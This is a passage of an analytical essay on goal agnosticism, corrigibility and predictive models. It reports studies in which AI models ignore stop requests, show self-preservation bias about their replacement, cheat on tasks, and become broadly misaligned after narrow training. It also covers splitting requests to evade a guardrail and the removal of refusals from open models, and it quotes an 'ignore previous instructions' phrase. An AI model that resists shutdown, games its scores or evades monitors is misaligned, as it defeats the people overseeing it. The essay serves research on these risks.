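| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

With the explicit wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully. In a third of the failures under the first condition, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it doesn't rule one out.

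A commenter objected that this misses what is worrying. The models worked out that staying on would help them finish, and developers can't explicitly forbid every harmful step that would help with some task. Another commenter replied that reasoning about a single assigned task explains the results without any general drive to survive. Both explanations describe a failure of corrigibility. The difference matters for goal agnosticism because a wish to finish the maths disappears when nobody has assigned any.

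Thorstad makes a related distinction with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. The dog's preference before anyone asks is a poor predictor of what it will do when asked. Thorstad also points out that none of the models was doing anything harmful when the shutdown notice came, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would stop if it were causing a catastrophe.

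A larger study from October 2026 reduces the ambiguity about who is giving the order. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took logs of AI agents at work on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. The model could ask for a check of a digital signature that proved the request came from its operator. Seven models faced six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 logs, which made 63,000 tests. Two sets of logs came from standard benchmarks and the third from real developers' sessions. These are the percentages of tests in which a model didn't comply:

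| Model | SWE-bench (benchmark) | Terminal-Bench (benchmark) | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the real sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. When models gave a reason, they often said that the task came first or was nearly done. But some failures look like confusion. In 18.5% of the annotated failures in real sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone.

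In earlier runs without signatures, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench was 23% and Qwen's was 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read during a task. The right response was to carry on. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests and Fable 5 stopped for one. A model that obeys every stop request is therefore not ideal either, because anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it.

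Several details suggest that survival isn't the main motive. In the real sessions, models failed most often when they were simply asked to stop now, with no mention of termination, and much less often when a human overseer ordered them to terminate. Across both benchmarks without signatures, in 77% of failures the model carried on with the task as if nothing had happened. A pure text predictor might do the same, since a long work log is most likely to continue with more work.

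Role-play probably explains much of another set of results. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it. They asked each model twice whether to replace the system in use, first telling it that it was that system and then that it was the candidate. A model showed bias if it recommended against replacement in the first role and for it in the second. Thirteen of the 23 did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. GPT-5.2 did it in 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

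The bias followed whichever role the prompt assigned, so it is better evidence about the characters these models play than about any lasting wish to survive. More reasoning before the answer also reduced the bias. The version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length scored 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version.

A model can reliably accept shutdown and still cheat to raise its score instead of doing what the user wanted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But the model almost never ignored a signed request to stop.

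### porby's test for goals in the model

porby has proposed a more direct way to look for goals that belong to the model. Take many real texts, cut each in half, and have the model write a new second half. Then choose a possible goal, write a function *R* that scores how well a text serves it, and compare the scores:

$$D_R=\text{average }R(\text{model's endings})-\text{average }R(\text{real endings}).$$

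Suppose *R* measures how strongly a text urges people to give AI systems more computing power. Some real authors urge this, so a good predictor's endings should sometimes urge it too, but on average no more strongly than the real endings do. A large difference in either direction would suggest that the model is slanting its predictions. Ordinary errors also produce differences, so porby would compare many scoring functions instead of setting a fixed threshold. The characters' goals add little to the difference, since the real texts also contain people pursuing goals.

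The test can't cover every goal because there is no limit to the number of scoring functions, and each run checks only the ones somebody thought to write. A model might also favour its goal only in rare situations that the sample misses, or hide it if it recognised the test. porby suggests training a second network to detect goal-like bias of any kind, but that network would learn from known examples and might miss unfamiliar kinds of bias.

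Assistants pose a further difficulty because developers deliberately train them to write differently from ordinary text. porby would compare an assistant with the same model before its further training, assuming that the earlier model had no goals of its own. Slanted predictions would then show what the further training had added, but would not test that assumption.

porby had not finished running such tests when the proposal appeared. The *FAQ* accepts that small experiments can't prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, but says that evidence against it would be a huge update. The study of o3 is the closest thing so far to that kind of evidence. It too examined a single candidate goal, which the researchers had to guess in advance.

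### What researchers have measured

| Property | What the experiments cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | How far ahead models compute, and whether they favour the grader | Whether a model would give up approval now to get more later |
| Goal agnosticism | Sensitivity to one possible goal, the grader's approval | Other standing preferences, and how often random behaviour is dangerous |
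| Non-agency | What models do with a task that someone has given them | Whether the model has any goals when nobody has given it a task |
| Tool AI | Nothing, since this depends on the software and its users | How carefully people check what a system proposes |
| Corrigibility | Whether models stop on request | Whether they would report a broken stop control or accept a change of goals |

Even 63,000 tests are far too few to check porby's sampling condition, which requires the chance of a dangerous optimiser to be far below one in 1,000. On the real sessions, four models had no recorded failures in 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, a model that failed once in every 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of recording no failures, because 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is about 0.05. The tests also reused the same 50 sessions, so they provide less information than 3,000 independent tests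 would. Ignoring a stop request is also a much milder event than the one porby's condition describes.

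## What happens when a predictor is given the wrong conditions?

A predictor given the wrong conditions will accurately predict the wrong thing. It can respond to a well-meant request with a harmful output even if it has no goals, because the harm comes from whatever author or character the conditions made likely. porby's sampling condition offers little protection against this, since people don't choose their prompts at random.

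*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the problem. It mostly assumes that developers have built a pure predictor with no hidden goals, and describes the mistakes people could still make in using it.

### Conditioning as a Bayesian update

A prompt works as evidence. From the text so far, the model infers what sort of world and author would have produced it, and then predicts what comes next. The inference can run backwards in time. If someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably in the ground today. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a type of author *A* given the evidence *E* is

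$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)}{\sum_{A'}P(E\mid A')\,P(A')}.$$

Suppose a researcher asks for a scientific paper of exceptional quality. The numbers here are invented:

| Author | Share of all papers | Chance of reaching the quality | Product | Share of papers that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95% | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 8.4% |
| Careful AIs | 4.9% | 0.2 | 0.0098 | 87.1% |
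| Harmful AIs | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 4.4% |

Although the researcher only asked for quality, the harmful share rises from 0.1% to about 4.4% because harmful AIs reach the standard 500 times as often as people do. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because it would only reproduce these shares more exactly.

Reward can act as evidence in the same way. Suppose developers train a model to earn a reward *r* and penalise it for moving away from its original probabilities $p_0$. In the ideal case, the new probability of an output *x* is

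$$p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, two extra points of reward make an output about seven times likelier relative to the others. If β is 0.1, they make it nearly 500 million times likelier.

Real training only approximates this. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, with a new condition. If the model has instead become an agent that pursues reward, their advice on choosing conditions no longer applies.

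### Requests that leave too much open

Users can condition a model on what a text looks like, but not directly on whether it is true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model produced an essay about why no single solution exists, which is a sensible guess at what a document with that title would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the prompt (ARC is a research group in the field), the model produced an announcement of a full solution. The second prompt may have led to a better attempt at the problem or just to an imitation of a more confident author, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two.

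A textbook that claims to solve the problem, with glowing endorsements, might also be an April Fools' joke. The paper proposes adding evidence, such as the site and date of publication, independent technical reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements. This should be enough, according to the paper, which doesn't treat confusion between fact and fiction as a likely cause of catastrophe.

Rewards leave gaps too. A reward for helpfulness might select a helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful, since both would earn the same score. porby's example of the recipe request that returns a script for a powerful new agent also has a gap, since the user never said that the answer should be food.

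### Asking for more than people could write

An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in other fields as AIs improve, so a model asked for outstanding work will be increasingly likely to predict an AI's work. If the model thinks some of those AIs are harmful, it may predict a paper that one of them wrote to manipulate readers.

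The model only has to understand that harmful AIs could exist and what they might try. It doesn't need to have seen such a paper or be superintelligent itself. A human researcher trying to write what a malicious superintelligence would write isn't superintelligent either, but following their advice would still be unwise.

The simplest remedy is to ask for less. If half of human experts and 90% of both kinds of AI can reach a lower standard, the harmful share is under 0.2%. The paper suggests trying a series of increasingly demanding conditions and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because asking for more than the model can do only adds risk. According to the paper, even careful conditioning will probably stop being safe beyond what some group of very capable people could achieve in perhaps five years.

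Another remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is rare, for example because a war has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This works only while the description remains believable. Say the model gives a 0.1% chance that a hidden AI already exists and can fake any evidence, and the described events would otherwise have a chance of one in 10,000. The hidden AI then becomes the best explanation, with a probability of

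$$\frac{0.001\times 1}{0.001\times 1+0.999\times 0.0001}\approx 91\%.$$

Very unlikely conditions might also lead the model to treat its data as coming from a simulation, and the authors doubt any choice of conditions can fix this.

Splitting the work into many modest requests makes each condition more believable. But the researcher can't feed each result into the next request, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is less believable than the same research done over a year. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has a 4.4% chance of drawing on a harmful author, 23 runs have about a 65% chance of including at least one.

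Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model never predicts an AI author. The filter would have to be almost perfect, and a harmful AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would limit the damage, but according to the paper, most of what people want from a powerful AI doesn't come in that form.

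Hubinger and colleagues recognise that, without some remedy, the method helps only in worlds that were going to be fine anyway. Predicting the real future is probably safe if harmful AIs are unlikely to appear in it, but dangerous if they are likely to appear.

The reasoning is sound for an ideal predictor, but the evidence that real models behave this way was thin, mostly a few outputs from GPT-3.5. In one, the model wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that its author was an AI writer. When the researchers asked it to name the author at the start of the article instead, it named someone called Sophia. They caution that the model's further training might have inclined it to call itself an AI.

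### Drift over long outputs

The change from Sophia to an AI writer may also be a case of drift. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its context, so each odd phrase is evidence of an odd author and makes another odd phrase more likely. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby gives the example of a professional question-and-answer service that gradually turns into an obsessive stalker.

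If a model has a 99.9% chance of staying on course at each step of a task, and nothing brings it back once it strays, it has only about a 37% chance of staying on course for 1,000 steps. A check every 100 steps that catches and repairs nine in ten departures raises the chance of finishing on course to about 91%.

porby compares this to a long drive with a map, where a driver can take many wrong turns and still arrive. The proposed map is a special token, inserted at intervals, that stands for an instruction to look back over the text for mistakes. Separate monitors could do the same from outside. The outside monitors seem safer, because a character that has drifted far enough may no longer treat the token as a reason to correct itself.

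### Predictions that influence what they predict

A town might publish a predictor's forecast of whether its only petrol station will run out of fuel on Friday. If the forecast gives a 99% chance of a shortage, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the station runs out 99% of the time. If it gives 10%, they behave normally and the station runs out 10% of the time, so either forecast is perfectly calibrated.

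They don't have the same expected loss, however. For a calibrated forecast *q*, the expected loss is

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

which is about 0.06 for the 99% forecast and 0.33 for the 10% forecast. A model that chose its forecasts to be accurate would therefore announce the shortage, because a panic is easier to predict than an ordinary Friday. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same preference on a larger scale, since very predictable worlds are rarely good ones. They point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

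People who dislike a forecast can't always keep it from coming true by ignoring it. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a share price will fall, and investors sell. Each is better off selling, even though they would all prefer the price to rise.

A consequence-blind model wouldn't choose the shortage forecast for its low loss, but it still has to publish one of the two forecasts. Its training doesn't determine which one, because its predictions never affected the historical text it learned from. A stricter kind of consequence-blindness, in which the model ignores its own influence even when estimating what will happen, would determine the choice. The paper expresses doubt that ordinary training would produce this stricter kind.

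They also consider a commitment to ignore the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The town would then ask what happens on a Friday when everyone ignores the forecast. This removes the forecast's direct influence, but another AI might guess the forecast and act on it. They conclude that the safest worlds to predict are those with no powerful AIs, which are harder to arrange than worlds with no harmful ones.

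porby is less worried, arguing in the *FAQ* that even a short prompt contains enough information to narrow down a prediction of this kind. A model would also need a consistent bias to choose harmful answers across many different prompts. But *Using predictors in corrigible systems* concedes that even slight influence over the thing predicted may leave the answer unconstrained. It asks whether training on trillions of such predictions, each with a simple and harmless answer, would carry over to new cases.

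### When training supplies the wrong character

Developers can also set the wrong conditions through further training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds new ones.

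GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, such as praising Nazi ideas or saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

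Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply.

This is expected if training examples are evidence about a character. Suppose a malicious assistant starts out a million times less likely than a harmless one, but is twice as likely to give each insecure answer. After 20 such answers the two are about equally likely, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. The model was trained on 6,000 of them. If the user asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so the answers provide little evidence of malice.

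The researchers also trained a model with no assistant training, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. This model had learned only to predict text. At first it answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a web-programming task, and it then gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Broad training on prediction evidently doesn't protect a model from the effects of narrow training afterwards.

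Later work found that the effect is common but uneven. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models it tested, including Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o, where the largest change was a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. However, it cites an earlier study that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B.

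*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites one group's finding that a broad change of character is an easier solution for a model than a narrow one. Even harmless data, such as outdated names for birds, can shift the identity a model adopts.

### Fixes that hide the problem

In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the coding model was still improving at its task when its misalignment began to grow, so stopping training early is not a simple fix. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong alternative that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

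Inspecting the data may not work either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

Mixing in good examples seems to work at first. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They then asked the usual questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

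| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python string, 20% insecure code | Python string, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

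Later training on good examples had the same weakness. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, models could pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which each bad training example comes with a statement that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding task. The behaviour is then weaker evidence of a malicious character. This eliminated misalignment on the usual questions, but the statement could bring it back, as could similar statements with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the model had generated the training examples itself or when those examples included written reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its own models, probably under conditions closer to these.

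These findings fit porby's theory. The harmful character appears only under certain conditions, so the model might still have no unconditional preferences about the world. But a request for a Python string is ordinary, and nobody who typed one would think they were choosing a malicious assistant.

### Can a strong predictor make up for the mistakes?

porby's main answer to these errors is that a strong predictor infers what people mean. In the *FAQ*, GPT-4 gives reasonable advice on a complicated social dilemma, drawing on a mass of human values that porby doubts anyone could write down as a target for an optimiser. The second part of the answer is that small errors are survivable when no strong optimiser is there to exploit them.

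Emergent misalignment supports the second part better than the first. The misaligned answers were scattered across subjects and didn't serve a common goal, so ordinary monitoring would have a good chance of noticing them. But the models seem to have become misaligned by inferring harmful intent from 6,000 pieces of unexplained insecure code, an inference they didn't seem to make when a user had asked for the same code. A model that is better at inferring what people leave unstated may also be more likely to draw conclusions its developers never intended.

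porby puts a similar objection into the *FAQ* as number 37. It says that porby overestimates three things: how well the training data teach a model to pursue a goal gently, how accurately people can aim it, and how reliable its understanding will be beyond the human level. A small error in the conditions might then let an extreme optimiser through. porby has no proof that this is wrong, but is about 90% confident that events will turn out closer to porby's expectations, assuming that AI develops along what porby considers the most likely path. The example of the exceptional paper shows why the objection matters. Extreme optimisers can be very rare in the data as a whole and much more common in the small part of it that a demanding request selects.

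The commenter who raised accidental loss of control described a different failure, in which a system is brilliant at inventing nanotechnology but only moderately good at checking its plans, and might not care enough to check them thoroughly. It could then do something vast and irreversible that neither its users nor any part of the system wanted. The commenter calls this a "didn't know my own strength" failure, and doubts that a careful agent with goals would make such a mistake.

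porby agreed that this could happen but classed it as accidental misuse by people, who would have failed to turn the model into an agent that makes sure before it acts. This settles who is responsible without making the accident less likely. A goal-agnostic model has no reason of its own to be careful, so caution is one more condition that people have to get right.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same indifference in a predictor's internal computation. To solve a hard problem, a predictor might search through possible programs, and it might run a harmful one. An agent that shared people's aims would try to avoid this, but a predictor "doesn't care". They suggest having the model audit its own searches, or having it reason in writing, in steps too small to contain a whole search.

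### What the other properties add

With a tool AI, a person can check the output before acting on it. That check should catch a script returned instead of a recipe, and perhaps a recipe for a poisonous fish dish. It is a weak defence against a paper written to deceive its reader. Hubinger and colleagues plan on the assumption that merely reading what a model predicts a malicious superintelligence would write is always fatal.

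Corrigibility lets people correct a mistake after they notice it, if it is still reversible. But a model's accepting correction doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. Dubiński and colleagues' models never resisted their retraining, yet the harmful character remained after 10,000 corrective examples.

Non-agency helps if the predictor also uses its data differently. Scientist AI's contextualisation is meant to let its estimator estimate whether a claim is true, rather than infer who would have written it. If that worked, a demanding request would have no harmful author to select.

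Myopia doesn't prevent the harm that a single bad output can cause. The predictor in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is already myopic, but a single forecast from it could still make the petrol station run out of petrol.

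## Do these properties prevent misuse?

None of the five properties prevents misuse, though some of them slow it down or give someone a chance to stop it. When the *FAQ* asks how goal agnosticism would stop bad actors, porby answers, "By itself, it doesn't!" porby thinks that people should treat a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons, and that such systems would be the greatest threat facing humanity, either directly or through what people built with them.

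In the 2023 discussion below the *FAQ*, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse. porby counts accidents such as badly chosen prompts as misuse, so the figure for deliberate harm would be lower. But porby still expected most of the danger to come from how people use AI systems, and much less from goals the systems develop themselves.

### Why a lack of goals doesn't limit capability

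porby's preference condition concerns what a system wants, and the sampling condition concerns what it does when nobody is steering it. Neither limits how well the system performs when somebody does steer it.

Training on prediction teaches dangerous skills in the same way as harmless ones. Suppose a training document describes a break-in to a computer network, and the next word depends on how a particular software flaw works. A model that has learned how the flaw works might give the correct word a probability of 90%, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. A model that hasn't might give it 1%, for a loss of about 4.6. The same probabilities would produce the same losses if the document were about gardening. The model therefore tends to learn whatever helps predict its training documents, and a person can later use what it learned for a harmful purpose.

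Scientist AI's estimator doesn't need goals to be useful, because Bengio and colleagues leave actions such as database searches and simulations to ordinary program code around it, but an attacker can write such code too.

A predictor can use its understanding of people to fill the gaps in an honest user's request, but it can do the same for someone planning a crime who doesn't know which details matter. porby advises against pushing a system to optimise as hard as it can, but this offers little protection against misuse, because serious harm doesn't require extreme optimisation. porby makes this point about quantilizers, agents that choose from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of searching for the single best one. Even a quantilizer limited to humanlike actions could be frightening with the wrong target, since it could act like a tireless human psychopath bent on genocide.

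### One harmful request, five systems

Suppose an extortionist wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand money to restore them, and asks an AI system for help.

A goal-agnostic model predicts what text would come next. If the extortionist writes the request as the opening of a skilled intruder's work log, the most likely continuation is more of the log. A random prompt would almost never produce this, but the extortionist chose the prompt deliberately. Goal agnosticism does mean the model has no scheme of its own, such as leaving itself a hidden way back into the network, but that benefits the extortionist as much as it would an honest user.

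A value-myopic system gives no weight to what happens to the hospital next week, so its short horizon gives it no reason to refuse. It wouldn't prepare later stages of the attack for its own benefit, but the extortionist can do the planning and ask for one step at a time. Training like MONA's could teach an agent to refuse if the overseer disapproved of break-ins. But an extortionist who trained a private copy would approve of them, so that copy could learn to help even though its horizon was the same.

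A non-agentic estimator doesn't break into networks itself, but the extortionist could still describe five ways in and ask how likely each is to work. The answers would spare the extortionist a lot of trial and error. Someone would still have to carry out the attack, and many would-be attackers lack the skill. They no longer need it once somebody connects the estimator to software that turns its answers into actions.

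A person reviews a tool's output before using it, and here that person is the extortionist. The review may still limit the damage, because an extortionist who checks every step can attack fewer hospitals than software running on its own. But the extortionist has the same incentive as the trading firm in Gwern's example to stop reviewing.

A corrigible system's behavior depends on who is entitled to correct it. If a company runs the system and the extortionist is an ordinary customer, the company can stop the attack when it notices and retrain the system to refuse similar requests. The system won't resist, so corrigibility helps the hospital.

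If the extortionist is in charge, perhaps through a stolen copy, corrigibility helps the attack. The system accepts a correction that removes its objection to harming patients. An actively corrigible system might also report that an old safety rule was still blocking part of the plan, and help remove it. A CAST agent, whose only top-level goal is corrigibility, would have no competing goal to give it a reason to object.

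A system with a firm aversion to harming patients would be safer if the extortionist controlled it, because it would refuse the request and resist retraining. But it would resist its developers just as firmly if training had given it a mistaken idea of harm. Corrigibility is therefore a bet that the judgement of the people in control will be better than the values training would otherwise have fixed in the system. The bet can fail even if nobody steals the system, since the lawful head of a company or government may misuse it.

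### Refusing to cause harm is a preference

Developers might want a goal-agnostic model that also refuses to help with attacks, but a refusal that holds for every input is inconsistent with the definition of goal agnosticism. porby discussed a similar case with a commenter on the *FAQ*.

The commenter imagined an agent with a strong curiosity about what people choose when free from outside pressure, and a strong aversion, something like nausea, to actions that could pass for experiments on people or on its own code. The commenter thought the curiosity would also protect people, because if they were dead, ill or deceived, the agent could never learn what they would have chosen freely. But porby doubted that this agent would be goal agnostic, because a system that avoids experimenting on people even when told to do it has a preference about doing it.

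The commenter objected that the definition excludes only unconditional preferences, while an agent can act despite nausea. porby replied that being outweighed doesn't make a preference conditional. Suppose someone values bread at −1, cheese at 100 and garlic at 1,000. They will choose garlic bread, worth 999, over cheese, but they still dislike bread. porby added that even a well-meaning departure from goal agnosticism counts as a departure, though not every departure leads to disaster.

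The same reasoning applies to the extortionist's request. If the model refuses to help with attacks whatever the input, it has a standing preference, so it isn't strictly goal agnostic. If it refuses only under certain conditions, such as a prompt that sets up a conscientious assistant, anyone who controls the prompt can leave those conditions out.

A very narrow restriction might avoid the conflict. porby's definition lets a system have preferences about its own output, so a model could be goal agnostic and still never print a particular piece of attack code. But the extortionist could ask for the same program in another programming language. The model could recognise attacks in unfamiliar forms only by judging what its output would do to the hospital. If it always acted on that judgement, the simplest description of it would probably include a preference for keeping hospitals running.

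porby's solution is to add protections of this kind step by step on top of the goal-agnostic model. Another commenter thought this was not enough, because keeping such systems out of incompetent or malicious hands forever seems nearly impossible. Preventing misuse might require something as forceful as a maximiser, and people would then be back to the original problem of giving a maximiser exactly the right goal. porby agreed that the solution would have to be strong, but expected something close to the everyday idea of corrigibility to be strong enough, and to arrive before dangerous optimisers became common. This reply doesn't explain how one person's corrigible system would stop another person from misusing a different copy. It seems to depend on responsible people getting the strongest systems first and using them for protection.

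### A predictor as a guardrail

LawZero excludes deliberate misuse from its safety case for Scientist AI, but proposes using the estimator to monitor other AI systems. The estimator would examine another system's history and proposed actions, estimate whether those actions might cause harm, and block any that might.

This design puts the refusal in a different place. In the account by Bengio and colleagues, the designers write down a harmful event *H*, and the software around the estimator *Q* withholds an answer when

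$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ \ge\ \alpha,$$

where logit *p* means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The estimator only supplies the two probabilities. The aversion to *H* belongs to the surrounding software, so the estimator can remain without preferences while the whole system refuses to cause harm.

Suppose *H* is an attack that shuts down a hospital. If releasing an answer raises the attack's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the left side is about 1.1. The guardrail blocks the answer if α is 1 and releases it if α is 2. Whoever controls the software can therefore weaken the guardrail by raising α, and can also redefine *H* or delete the check.

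An outsider could try to get past the guardrail by splitting the request into parts. With α at 0.5, ten answers that each added 0.4 would all pass. If their effects added up, the odds of an attack would rise by a factor of about 55. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can have a large combined effect, and suggest a shared risk budget for them. A budget would work less well against someone who spread the questions over many accounts.

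The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false when the hospital's own security staff ask how an intruder could get in. Choosing *H* is even harder. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect *H* can still be useful, and one of their examples directly covers a form of misuse, in which too much economic, computing or political power is concentrated in one actor's hands.

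They also expect the design to resist some attacks on the estimator itself. Contextualisation would record a hidden command such as "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, so the estimator wouldn't treat it as an order. They consider this protection partial, and their safety case doesn't cover people who try to trick the system.

### Access, refusals and missing knowledge

Other protections against misuse depend on who can use a system, what it refuses to do and what it has learned. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks at how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack.

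Access limits are the most direct protection. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can refuse customers, watch for signs of an attack and close accounts. One commenter on the *FAQ* recommended this arrangement and could not see how a system that users were free to modify could be consistently safe. Governments can limit access too. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that use AI to find security flaws.

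Trained refusals leave the dangerous skill in the model and teach the assistant character not to use it for certain requests. porby noted that people had to make an effort to get GPT-4 past its refusals. That is reassuring about accidents, but an attacker is willing to make the effort and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be about 95%.

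Some models hardly refuse at all. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, its safeguards didn't block requests for help with cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the institutes' own assessment, found K3 much less skilled at cyberattacks than the newest leading models. Weak refusals matter more as models become more skilled, and K3's successor was much more skilled than K3.

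For that successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to remove some of the skill itself. It took cyberattack material out of the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. A predictor gets no penalty for failing to predict text it never sees, so removing the text also removes the direct pressure to learn from it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

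| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but this took away only about a sixth of the 57.2 percentage points that the new version would otherwise have gained over K3. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. Repairing a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

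This overlap also means that removing hacking skill can hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that get little attention. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of serious security flaws that became known in October 2026 and a growing effort to repair them.

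Moonshot had the modest aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computers. AsiaOne notes that once weights are widely available, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

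People can also easily remove a model's refusals after an open release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their safety filters. Missing knowledge should be harder to restore, because changing the prompt or deleting a filter won't supply it. An attacker with enough computing power could still train the model on the material Moonshot left out.

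Open weights also change who gets to correct a corrigible model. The extortionist who downloads a copy takes over that role, and the developer can no longer shut that copy down. porby agreed with the commenter that open release of sufficiently strong systems would eventually mean "giving everyone end-the-world buttons". porby hoped developers would stop before that point but expected some serious harm along the way, because it is hard to change course within a year or two.
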